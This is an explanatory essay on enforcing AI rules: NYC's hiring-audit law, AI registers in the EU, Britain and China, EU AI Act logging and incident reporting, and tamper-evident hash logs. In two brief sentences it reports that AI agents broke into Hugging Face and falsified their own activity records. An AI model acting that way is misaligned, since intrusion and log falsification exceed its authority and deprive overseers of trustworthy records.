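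How the 32 companies were chosen matters more than the difference between one and 17. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. DCWP could therefore find defects in published audits, but not employers that had failed to publish one.

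For those, DCWP relied on complaints, and the complaint system didn't work. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP received very few real complaints in the two years. A better phone line would only partly fix this, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software played a part.

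Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). DCWP could therefore have asked silent employers which software they used and how much weight they gave it. DCWP also didn't follow its own enforcement workbook, or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

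DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and didn't have the resources to go much beyond complaints. Limited resources are a reasonable explanation for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. But the lack of evidence is a weak argument, because DCWP had looked for violations mainly where it was least likely to find them. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complained, to search for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 violations that the Comptroller had identified.

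The city's approach changed in 2026, when Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. With more staff, DCWP can question more employers, but the condition that triggers Local Law 144 hasn't changed, so the department still has to question them one at a time.

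### The case for a light law

Supporters can fairly say that the law helped create a market for auditing hiring software. Few companies offered such audits before the law, and the city gave them a standard calculation and some paying customers. Wright and colleagues also think the law made employers measure their tools and discuss whether they needed them. Some employers responded by giving up the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

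But a client that gets a bad audit result can give the software slightly less weight and decide that it no longer needs an audit. The risk of losing clients gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and the Comptroller's doubts about some auditors' independence and methods suggest that the city can't assume they are rigorous.

The law has no size threshold, although it is also said to spare small employers. A firm with five employees that relies on a CV-ranking program needs an audit, while a bank with 50,000 doesn't if it gives the program's score no more weight than an interview. The vague test for when an audit is required probably helps large companies more, since they have lawyers who can explain how to avoid meeting it. A bill in the New York State Senate exempted small employers more directly, by requiring audits only for employers with at least 100 employees. Local Law 144 already has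 a sensible provision for reducing costs, which lets employers that use the same tool share an audit if each contributes its own data or has never used the tool before.

A better argument for the current trigger is that it encourages employers to rely less on software. But this may not help applicants, because the human recruiters who replace the software may be more biased than it is, and nobody has to audit them.

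### What would make a missing audit informative

The city could keep the law's requirements light and still learn more from a missing audit. The table shows what a missing audit could mean if the city made each of three changes on its own. Wright and colleagues proposed the first two.

| Change | What a missing audit could still mean |
|---|---|
| None | No tool, an exempt tool, an audit that is hard to find, or a violation |
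| Employers file all audits on one public website | No tool, an exempt tool or a violation |
| The law covers any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight it gets | No tool, an audit that is hard to find, or a violation |
| Employers without a covered tool must file a declaration saying so | If there is no declaration either, a violation |

Only the compulsory declaration would make silence itself a violation. Suppose that, of 100 employers, five publish audits, 35 use no tool, 40 use an exempt tool and 20 break the law. At present, 95 publish nothing, and an official who picks one of them at random has a 21% chance of finding a violator. If declarations were compulsory, the 75 of them that obey the law would file one. If five of the violators filed nothing, the official could fine all five without learning anything about their software.

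The other 15 might file false declarations. Another 75 declarations would be true, so only one in six would be false, and the official would still have to investigate to find them. But each violator would have made a specific statement that an employee or a software vendor could contradict. For a similar reason, it was easier to prove that Cruise had filed a false crash report than to prove a fault in its driving. The city would need to penalize a false declaration at least as heavily as a missing audit, or employers would lie.

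Some employers in the Cornell study had posted voluntary statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. The law could still apply to them, because it also covers tools whose output outweighs every other criterion. A declaration that "no covered tool" is in use would be similarly weak, because the employer would still be judging what the law covers. It would be better to ask whether any software scores, ranks or classifies applicants and, if so, which product it is and how much weight its output gets. DCWP could then decide which tools are exempt and compare employers that use the same product but make different claims about it.

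Connecticut will require part of this information from October 2027, when employers must start giving applicants the trade name of a covered tool, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers won't have to have the tool audited. The duty applies only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so an employer that sends no notice could again have a lawful reason. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 whenever an employer uses AI for the employment decisions its law covers. That is closer to the broader trigger in the table, but an employer that uses no AI still doesn't have to say so.

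The duty to declare also needs to depend on facts that outsiders can check. If it applied only to employers that use hiring software, outsiders still couldn't tell whether an employer that filed nothing was exempt or in breach. The city could instead apply it to every employer that advertises a job in New York and has at least 100 employees. Both facts are fairly easy to establish, and small firms would not have to file. The Cornell study found no audit for 253 employers with openings in the city. Under this rule, each of them with at least 100 employees would either have a declaration on file or be in breach.

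## Public registers of AI systems in the European Union, Britain and China

A missing audit in New York City proves little, partly because nobody has a list of the employers that use hiring software. A register is an attempt to create such a list for AI systems. A missing entry can then reveal a violation, but only if somebody can learn of the system from another source, check that it is not in the register and show that the rule required an entry.

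Car number plates meet all of these conditions. A police officer can see the car, the plate identifies it, and almost every car on a public road must have one. AI systems are harder to check. Job applicants don't see the program that ranked them, the same program may go by several names, and its seller may have decided that the rule doesn't apply.

### The EU database and its gaps

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Leaving aside AI in products such as medical devices, a system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they put a system on the EU market, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

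| What goes in the database | Who enters it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit | Provider | Everyone |
| A public body's use of such a system | The public body | Everyone |
| Systems for these uses that the provider considers exempt | Provider | Everyone |
| Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Provider, and the public body that uses the system | The Commission and certain national authorities |

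Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers instead.

Private companies don't have to register their use of high-risk systems. A rejected borrower can therefore look up a credit-scoring program in the database but can't learn there whether a particular bank uses it. Journalists can't read the police and border entries, so they can't compare them with a contract or a leaked document. Public bodies do act as a check, because the Act forbids them to use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database and requires them to tell the supplier.

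### How providers exempt their own systems

A provider can decide for itself that a system intended for a listed use isn't high-risk, much as New York employers decide whether the audit law covers their software. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which rules out a program that profiles applicants in order to rank them.

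A provider must register its system even if it claims the exemption from high-risk status. If a recruitment program is missing from the database, its provider has broken the rule whether or not the program is high-risk. To prove this, an official only has to show that the provider intended the program for recruitment.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty. Providers would still have assessed the risk themselves but would no longer have had to register the exempted systems, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. They were right about accountability, because any missing entry could then have had an innocent explanation, as a missing audit can in New York.

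The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the duty in a simpler form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But entries will no longer include the provider's short summary of why the system is exempt or the list of countries where it is available. Readers will see which exemption a provider claims but not its reasons, and an official in Spain won't be able to search for exempted systems sold there. The change saves companies little work, since they must still write a full assessment and give it to national authorities on request.

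The amendments also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The amendments did not postpone the article on registration, but it has little practical effect until the definitions apply.

High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For several years, a system could therefore be missing from the register just because it was released before the cutoff. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know when the system was released and how its design has changed since.

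Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that fails to register a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the penalty for failing to register an exempted system depends on national law. A provider caught hiding a system could therefore have a reason to argue that the system was exempt.

### Britain's records of government algorithms

Britain's register covers the government's own software. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a standard form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool and how they use it. The government publishes the completed records online. The ATRS became compulsory for government departments in February 2024. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it is also compulsory for arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, if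 they deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The government's policy on scope limits the duty to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

Departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the register held nine records, none about AI used by the Home Office or in the welfare system. The UK government released a new batch on 17 December, and almost 30 records appeared in about two months, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

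Bad publicity may have hurried some departments, but the government had also just published its policy on which tools the standard covered, ten months after making the standard compulsory. Until then, departments had a reasonable excuse for not knowing. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, gave another reason for delays in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, saying that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

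The register had 33 records in January 2025. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust in AI at risk, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems 'hampering public sector adoption of AI'*. The committee also asked for an update on departments' compliance within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

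The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, an official progress page, gives a latest total of over 70 records, as of May 2025. It also states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year, which gave "a full picture" of central government's algorithms. That description is too generous, because the claim does not cover arm's-length bodies, tools that departments introduced after March 2025 or tools they overlooked. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

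Murray also explained that the standard is government policy rather than law. The government enforces it through spending controls, so before a team gets money for a relevant tool, it must commit to publishing a record. This is probably a better incentive than a fine, which would only move public money from one department to another. But the team only has to make a promise, and it may have spent the money by the time the record is due. The controls also don't cover AI features that arrive in updates to software the department already owns.

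### Comparing the register with government contracts

Outsiders can compare the British register with records of government purchases. The government publishes central government contracts above £12,000, and notices under the newer procurement law include the winning supplier's name, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Tussell, a company that sells data on public contracts, keeps a tracker of public sector AI purchases, which it last updated in November 2026.

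The Guardian's report used this kind of evidence, comparing the nine official records with dozens of public contracts for AI and algorithmic services. The comparison made it hard to believe that the register was nearly complete. But a contract rarely proves that a specific system was left off the register. One of the Guardian's examples was a police procurement body's tender for facial recognition software, worth up to £20 million. A tender shows only that somebody intends to buy software, and the standard isn't compulsory for police forces. A contract notice is most useful as a reason to ask the department, for example through a freedom of information request, whether it uses the tool and what the tool does.

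Campaigners started their own list before the official standard became compulsory. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) listed 41 tools at its launch in February 2023 and 55 by that October, far more than the official register had a year later. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S, found that the official register had improved slightly since the Guardian's report but still lacked many high-risk systems that British civil society groups had identified.

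With two lists, researchers can also estimate how many tools are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the official register has 70 tools, an outside list has 55, and 11 tools are on both. The official register then contains 11 of the 55 tools that outsiders found, or 20%. If it covers the same share of all tools, the total is about

70 / 0.20 = 350

and 280 tools are missing from the register. (The overlap of 11 is invented.) The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to appear on the other. In practice it probably does, because a department may register a tool after journalists write about it. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate of the total is too low. The lists would also have to use the same definition of a tool and cover the same bodies and dates.

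### China's filing numbers

China comes closest to giving AI services an identifier like a car's number plate. A company must file its AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The test is vague, but in practice it covers most public chatbots.

Some products in China need two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies file algorithms with the national regulator and generative AI services with its provincial offices. A shopping app with a recommendation algorithm and a chatbot would need both filings. An app that uses another company's filed model through an API, a connection between programs, needs only a local registration.

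In China, a live product must prominently display its model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The regulator publishes lists of filed and registered services. If a chatbot shows no number, or one that isn't listed, a user can spot a probable violation without knowing how the software works.

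The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert with those in Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
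| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |

Chinese rules on AI-generated media that took effect in January 2023 require app stores to verify that apps covered by the rules have completed their security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove those that break the rules. In August 2023 Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that such services needed official permits. Because most apps need a store to reach their customers, the regulator can detect many violations without doing its own search. The check doesn't catch chatbots on websites, since they don't pass through a store.

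Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company that refuses to correct a missing filing faces a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000 at most). Losing access to customers matters far more. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. The campaign targeted unfiled services, but the total also includes other offences. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes AI enforcement as significantly more intense in late 2025, but one of its examples, the filing of 73 more services, is evidence of compliance rather than punishment.

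China's filing system for generative AI is also a form of prior approval. Official guidance from 2024 told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering political content among other subjects, and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Regulators review the results and can delay the launch. A filing number therefore shows that officials have accepted the service, and the system also serves as a tool of censorship. Algorithm filing is closer to a true register, because a company has ten working days after launch to complete it. A country that doesn't want to license chatbots could still copy the displayed number and the checks by app stores.

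### Registers of frontier models and their developers

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models. Developers would give the government information such as a model's size and architecture, the data and computation used to train it, and its test results. Governments would enforce registration mainly by barring customers from using unregistered models, with fines as a backup. The restriction on customers resembles the EU's rule for public bodies but would also apply to private companies.

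Under a ban on using unregistered models, a developer that doesn't register could lose its customers, which would hurt it much more than a typical fine. Customers can easily check whether a model is registered, but nobody outside the company can make that check for a model it never sells. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no customers could have enforced the ban.

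New York's RAISE Act creates a register of developers rather than AI systems. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement must give all the company's business names, along with its addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer renews it every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed.

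The penalty for not filing, or for failing to correct false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The penalty may still be enough, because a developer gains almost nothing by staying off the list. It would still owe its share of the office's running costs, and frontier developers are too few and too well known to hide.

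For the same reason, officials won't learn much from the list. They already know that OpenAI exists, but they may not know which models it is running internally. The law lets New York's new office decide what else the statement must contain, so the office could ask developers to list their models. It would then have to decide what counts as one model.

### When a modified model is a new one

A company that wants to avoid a register can split a system, rename it or modify it. A provider in the EU could, for example, divide a recruitment program into one product that reformats CVs, another that flags missing documents and a third that ranks the applicants, then claim an exemption for the first two. Exempted systems also need an entry, so all three products should appear in the database. But readers will no longer see the reasons for the exemptions, which might have revealed how the products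 fit together.

Renaming is easier to deal with. Under the EU's Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including registration. China requires apps to display the name of the model they use, which helps users connect a renamed product to its underlying model.

Modification is the hardest of these to handle, because developers change their models all the time. Officials would receive thousands of trivial updates if every change required a new entry. But without any such requirement, a developer could register a weak model and gradually turn it into a dangerous one under the same entry. The table compares four tests that a register could use.

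| What makes a model new | Why a lawmaker might choose it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A new name | Anyone can check it | A company can keep the old name for a new model |
| Any change to the weights | A hash, a short code calculated from a file, detects even the smallest change | Routine updates all count as new models |
| A large amount of extra training | The developer can calculate it from its own records | Cheap changes can be dangerous, and a company can spread training over several rounds |
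| A large change in test results | It is closest to what officials care about | The answer depends on which tests the developer runs |

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original took 30 units of computation, and three companies in turn modify it using nine units each. If officials compare each modification with the original separately, none passes the threshold of ten units, although together they add 90% to the original computation. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less than a third of the original computation, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming the provider of a new one.

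When the original developer keeps training a model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model, however much it has improved. California instead lets each developer define a substantial modification in its own framework, as in the case of Google's Deep Think.

A register would work better if it didn't depend on a single rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. Each model could have a permanent number, and the developer could add a dated line to the entry for every version it puts into use, with the version's hash and the number of the model it came from. Only a large change in training or test results would require a full new entry. An official investigating an accident could then ask for the weights of the version involved, calculate their hash and compare it with the entry. A mismatch would show that the developer had changed the model without recording it or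 had handed over the wrong file.

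## Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

An official can use a register to find out which version of an AI system a company was using, but needs a log to find out how the system treated a particular person on a particular day. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to record their operation automatically. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months and show them to the authorities on request. However, the Act lets companies decide most of what goes into the logs, and it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

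### What the logs must record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most high-risk systems, the article gives no further detail about what to log.

The provider of a recruitment program could satisfy the Act's logging requirement by recording each applicant's CV and score and the version of the software. It could also log only error messages and the times when the program started and stopped, then argue that these were the relevant events. An official who received the shorter log couldn't tell how the program had treated anyone, and would have trouble proving that the provider had broken the law.

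Article 12 is much more precise about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with those in a database). The table applies the article's minimum requirements to an invented police search.

| What the log must contain | Example | What an official can check |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time when each use started and ended | 8 March 2028, 14:02 to 14:31 | Whether the police had permission to search at that time |
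| The database that the system searched | A list of missing persons | Whether the police could lawfully use that list |
| The input that led to a match | A face from a station camera | Whether the image was clear enough to rely on |
| The people who verified the result | Two named officers | Whether two people checked the match, as the Act normally requires |

An official can compare each of these fields with evidence outside the log. For example, the duty roster will show whether an officer named in the log was on holiday that day.

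The EU could write a similar list for hiring software. It could require each log entry to contain the time, the software version, the job, the information the program received, the applicant's score, the cutoff and the name of any employee who reviewed the result. A provider that left out the scores would then clearly be in breach, and nobody would have to argue about which events were relevant.

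Technical standards may eventually supply such a list. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. But the standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that postponed the high-risk rules, gives their delay as one of its reasons. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Article 12. Without either, each provider has to decide what its log should contain.

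The logging rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The exemption for older systems also covers copies sold later. An employer that buys a hiring program in 2029 could get one that keeps no log, if the provider sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

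### Who keeps the logs and who can read them

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For hiring software, the deployer is usually the employer. The 2026 amendments did not change any of the four articles in the table.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
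| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs after a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system and cooperate with authorities |

Whether a company controls a log depends largely on where the software runs. The company that runs it, whether the provider or the employer, may be the only one with a log. The Act doesn't require both to hold a copy, although Sanchirico's argument about concealment would support such a requirement. Because the duty to keep logs depends on control, each company can also say that the other has the log, unless their contract settles who keeps it.

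The duties to keep logs in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the system has generated. If an employer switches the recording off, there is nothing to keep. An authority would then have to rely on deployers' separate duty to follow the provider's instructions for use.

These articles do not give a rejected applicant the right to see the log. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and it can ask for the log. Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, must now request material created under the Act through the authority, which obtains it from the company if necessary. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power. Going through the authority may add only a short delay, but the company's retention period keeps running in the meantime.

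In some countries, it may not be clear whom to ask. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found in late July 2026 that several member states had still not appointed authorities a year after the deadline. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a final contact point, and three other countries had named one provisionally.

A company that fails to keep its logs faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to register a high-risk system. An authority can easily prove that a company has no log, but it will find it harder to prove that an existing log contains too little.

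### An applicant who finds out too late

Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman on 15 January 2028. The employer keeps its logs for six months, so it deletes her entry on 15 July. In September a former employee tells a newspaper that the program gave lower scores to women who had taken time off work to raise children. The rejected woman complains, but nobody can look up her score any more.

The employer may not have broken any rule. The Act requires it to keep the log for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Her lawyer could argue that six months is too short for hiring, because rejected applicants rarely find out quickly how the software treated them. *AI Act*, the European Commission's page on the law, acknowledges that it can be difficult to assess whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone. But the employer could reply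 that it met the six-month minimum, the only specific period the Act sets for keeping logs, and that data protection law forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary.

Some useful evidence would survive, because in mid-September the employer still has every entry since mid-March. If it has been using the same version of the program since January, an official can check whether the program gave lower scores to mothers in those months. If it did, that would support her claim, though it wouldn't show what score she received. If the provider updated the program in February, an official could learn little from the later entries about how it worked in January.

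The six-month minimum retention period is also much shorter than the time authorities have to act. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises many systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, can impose a fine up to five years after a violation. It can also order the companies it supervises to retain data, and courts can order companies to keep logs during a lawsuit, but these orders can't recover data that has already been deleted.

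The EU could require employers to keep hiring logs for as long as an applicant can sue, but that would mean storing millions of CVs for years. A cheaper and less intrusive rule would let employers delete the CV after six months but require them to keep the score, the cutoff, the software version and the applicant's contact details until the applicant can no longer sue.

### Reporting a serious incident without destroying the evidence

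Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, even if no authority has asked for the log. Serious incidents are those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

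The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement". That term broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, the Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

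Discrimination by a hiring program can count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But the draft says that a breach of fundamental rights must be "on a large scale", and gives no number. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already warned that the threshold would be hard to apply uniformly, particularly for high-risk systems. A provider that has sold its program to 200 employers may be unable to tell how many applicants it has affected without the employers' logs. The Act requires deployers, such as these employers, to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

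After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. Under Article 73, the provider may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it tells the authorities first. Without this rule, a company could retrain a discriminatory program, test the new version and truthfully report that it had found no bias. California's reporting law has no such rule for AI developers.

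The Commission's draft interprets the rule broadly. Its examples of alterations include software updates, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files, but not deleting logs on schedule. The provider in the hiring example could argue that routine deletion is neither an investigation nor a change to the system. An official could answer that the draft's purpose is to ensure that someone can still reconstruct what happened, which is impossible without the log. The final guidance could settle this by saying that scheduled deletion must stop once a company learns of a serious incident.

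The rule also allows a provider to change the program the same day it informs the authority, although the authority has seven days to take measures. This flexibility is reasonable because a hospital shouldn't have to keep using a dangerous program while officials study it. But the article would be stronger if it required the provider to save a copy of the old version and its logs before installing the new one. The provider could then fix the danger and still preserve the evidence.

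Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The delay applies only to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same interpretation and adds that the amendment brought reporting forward for some products containing AI. The duty to report therefore began 16 months before the earliest duty to keep the logs that a good report would depend on.

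Providers may not have to report anything yet. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so an authority would have a weak case for punishing a company that didn't report an incident in 2026.

The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the final version had still not appeared in late July 2026. The draft contains several blanks, including one at the end of its list of alterations.

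The Act's list of violations that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover doesn't include Article 73, which sets the reporting rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) applies that maximum to breaches of those rules, but a provider under national supervision could argue that its penalty depends on national law. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the amending law removes the doubt by extending the fine to every applicable provision.

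### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

Article 73 forbids some changes to the evidence, but an official still needs a way to detect them. A company that controls an ordinary log can replace a score of 48 with 84 without the log showing the change. In a tamper-evident log, each entry depends on the one before it, so the change would be detectable.

The method uses hashes, the short codes that can also identify a version of a model. A hash function turns text of any length into a code of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a different code. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces codes of 32 bytes. To add an entry to the log, the program:

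1. takes the text of the new entry
2. attaches the hash of the previous entry
3. calculates a hash of the two together
4. stores the result next to the new entry.

In symbols, if *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, its hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

A toy version, simple enough to calculate by hand, multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of zero. The table shows four applicants' scores, and what happens if the employer changes the second score to hide that the program marked that applicant down.

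| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 48, changed to 84 | 34 | 70 |
| 3 | 71 | 73 | 81 |
| 4 | 55 | 74 | 98 |

The employer changed only one score, but every hash from that entry onward is different. If it leaves the old hashes in the file, an inspector who recalculates them will find that they no longer match the scores. (With only 100 possible codes, a cheat could easily adjust a few scores until the last hash came out as 74 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

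But the employer can also recalculate the hashes. A computer can do this for a long log in seconds, and the result is a consistent chain that ends in 98. An inspector who sees only the new file has no reason to suspect that it used to end in 74. The employer therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the regulator received 74 in January and the employer produces a chain ending in 98 in September, the regulator knows that somebody has altered the log.

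Lodging a hash takes almost no effort and doesn't give the regulator any applicant's data. How often the employer lodges one matters more, because it can change any entries made since the last hash without being detected. If it lodges a hash every evening, it can do this only to that day's entries. Daily hashes also help the regulator find an edit to older entries, by showing the first day on which the log no longer matches the lodged hash. If the employer lodges a hash only once a year, it has up to a year to alter entries undetected.

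### Proving one entry in a million

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inconvenient. To show that an applicant's entry belongs to a chain of a million, the employer would have to give the inspector every later entry, including other people's data, so that the inspector could recalculate the hashes up to the latest one.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the program calculates a hash for each entry. It then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash, and those of C and D into another. Finally, it combines these two into a single hash, called the root, which the employer lodges with the regulator.

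To prove that C is in the log, the employer needs to show only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, then combines that with the hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the lodged root, C was in the log when the employer lodged the root. The inspector learns nothing useful about the other applicants if the program added a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, someone could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against its hash.

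Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs only one more hash. Four entries require two hashes, eight require three, and a million require about 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites.

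### What hashes can't show

A hash can prove that an entry hasn't changed since the company lodged it, but not that the entry was true. If an employer's program gives an applicant a score of 48 but records 84, the chain will protect the false score. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own activity records, and hashing those records afterwards would only have preserved the false version.

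A chain also can't reveal an event that never reached the log. An employer could run the program on a second computer with logging switched off, reject the applicants it dislikes, and submit only the others to the official system. Or it could keep two logs with valid chains, an accurate one for its own managers and a falsified one whose hashes it sends to the regulator.

A company that lodges different roots with different outsiders is easier to catch, because the regulator and an auditor can compare what they received. To detect a second system or an invented log, an official needs evidence that the company doesn't control. For example, a job website may know that 1,000 people applied for a post. If the employer's log has only 700 entries for that post, the other 300 need an explanation.

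### How OpenAI lost its customers' log entries

Log entries can also go missing by accident. OpenAI gives business customers an audit log of changes to their accounts on its API platform, which they use to connect their own software to its models. The log records, for example, who created an access key or added a user. According to OpenAI (2026), a mistake in November 2025 caused some of these records to disappear. The company noticed on 19 February 2026, after customers complained.

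While OpenAI was splitting a large service into smaller ones, engineers didn't correctly set a configuration value that one of the new services needed to send events to the log. The service still created keys and added users as normal, but it sent nothing to the log. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that could have caught the problem, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in log entries. Engineers fixed the error two hours and 17 minutes after they started looking.

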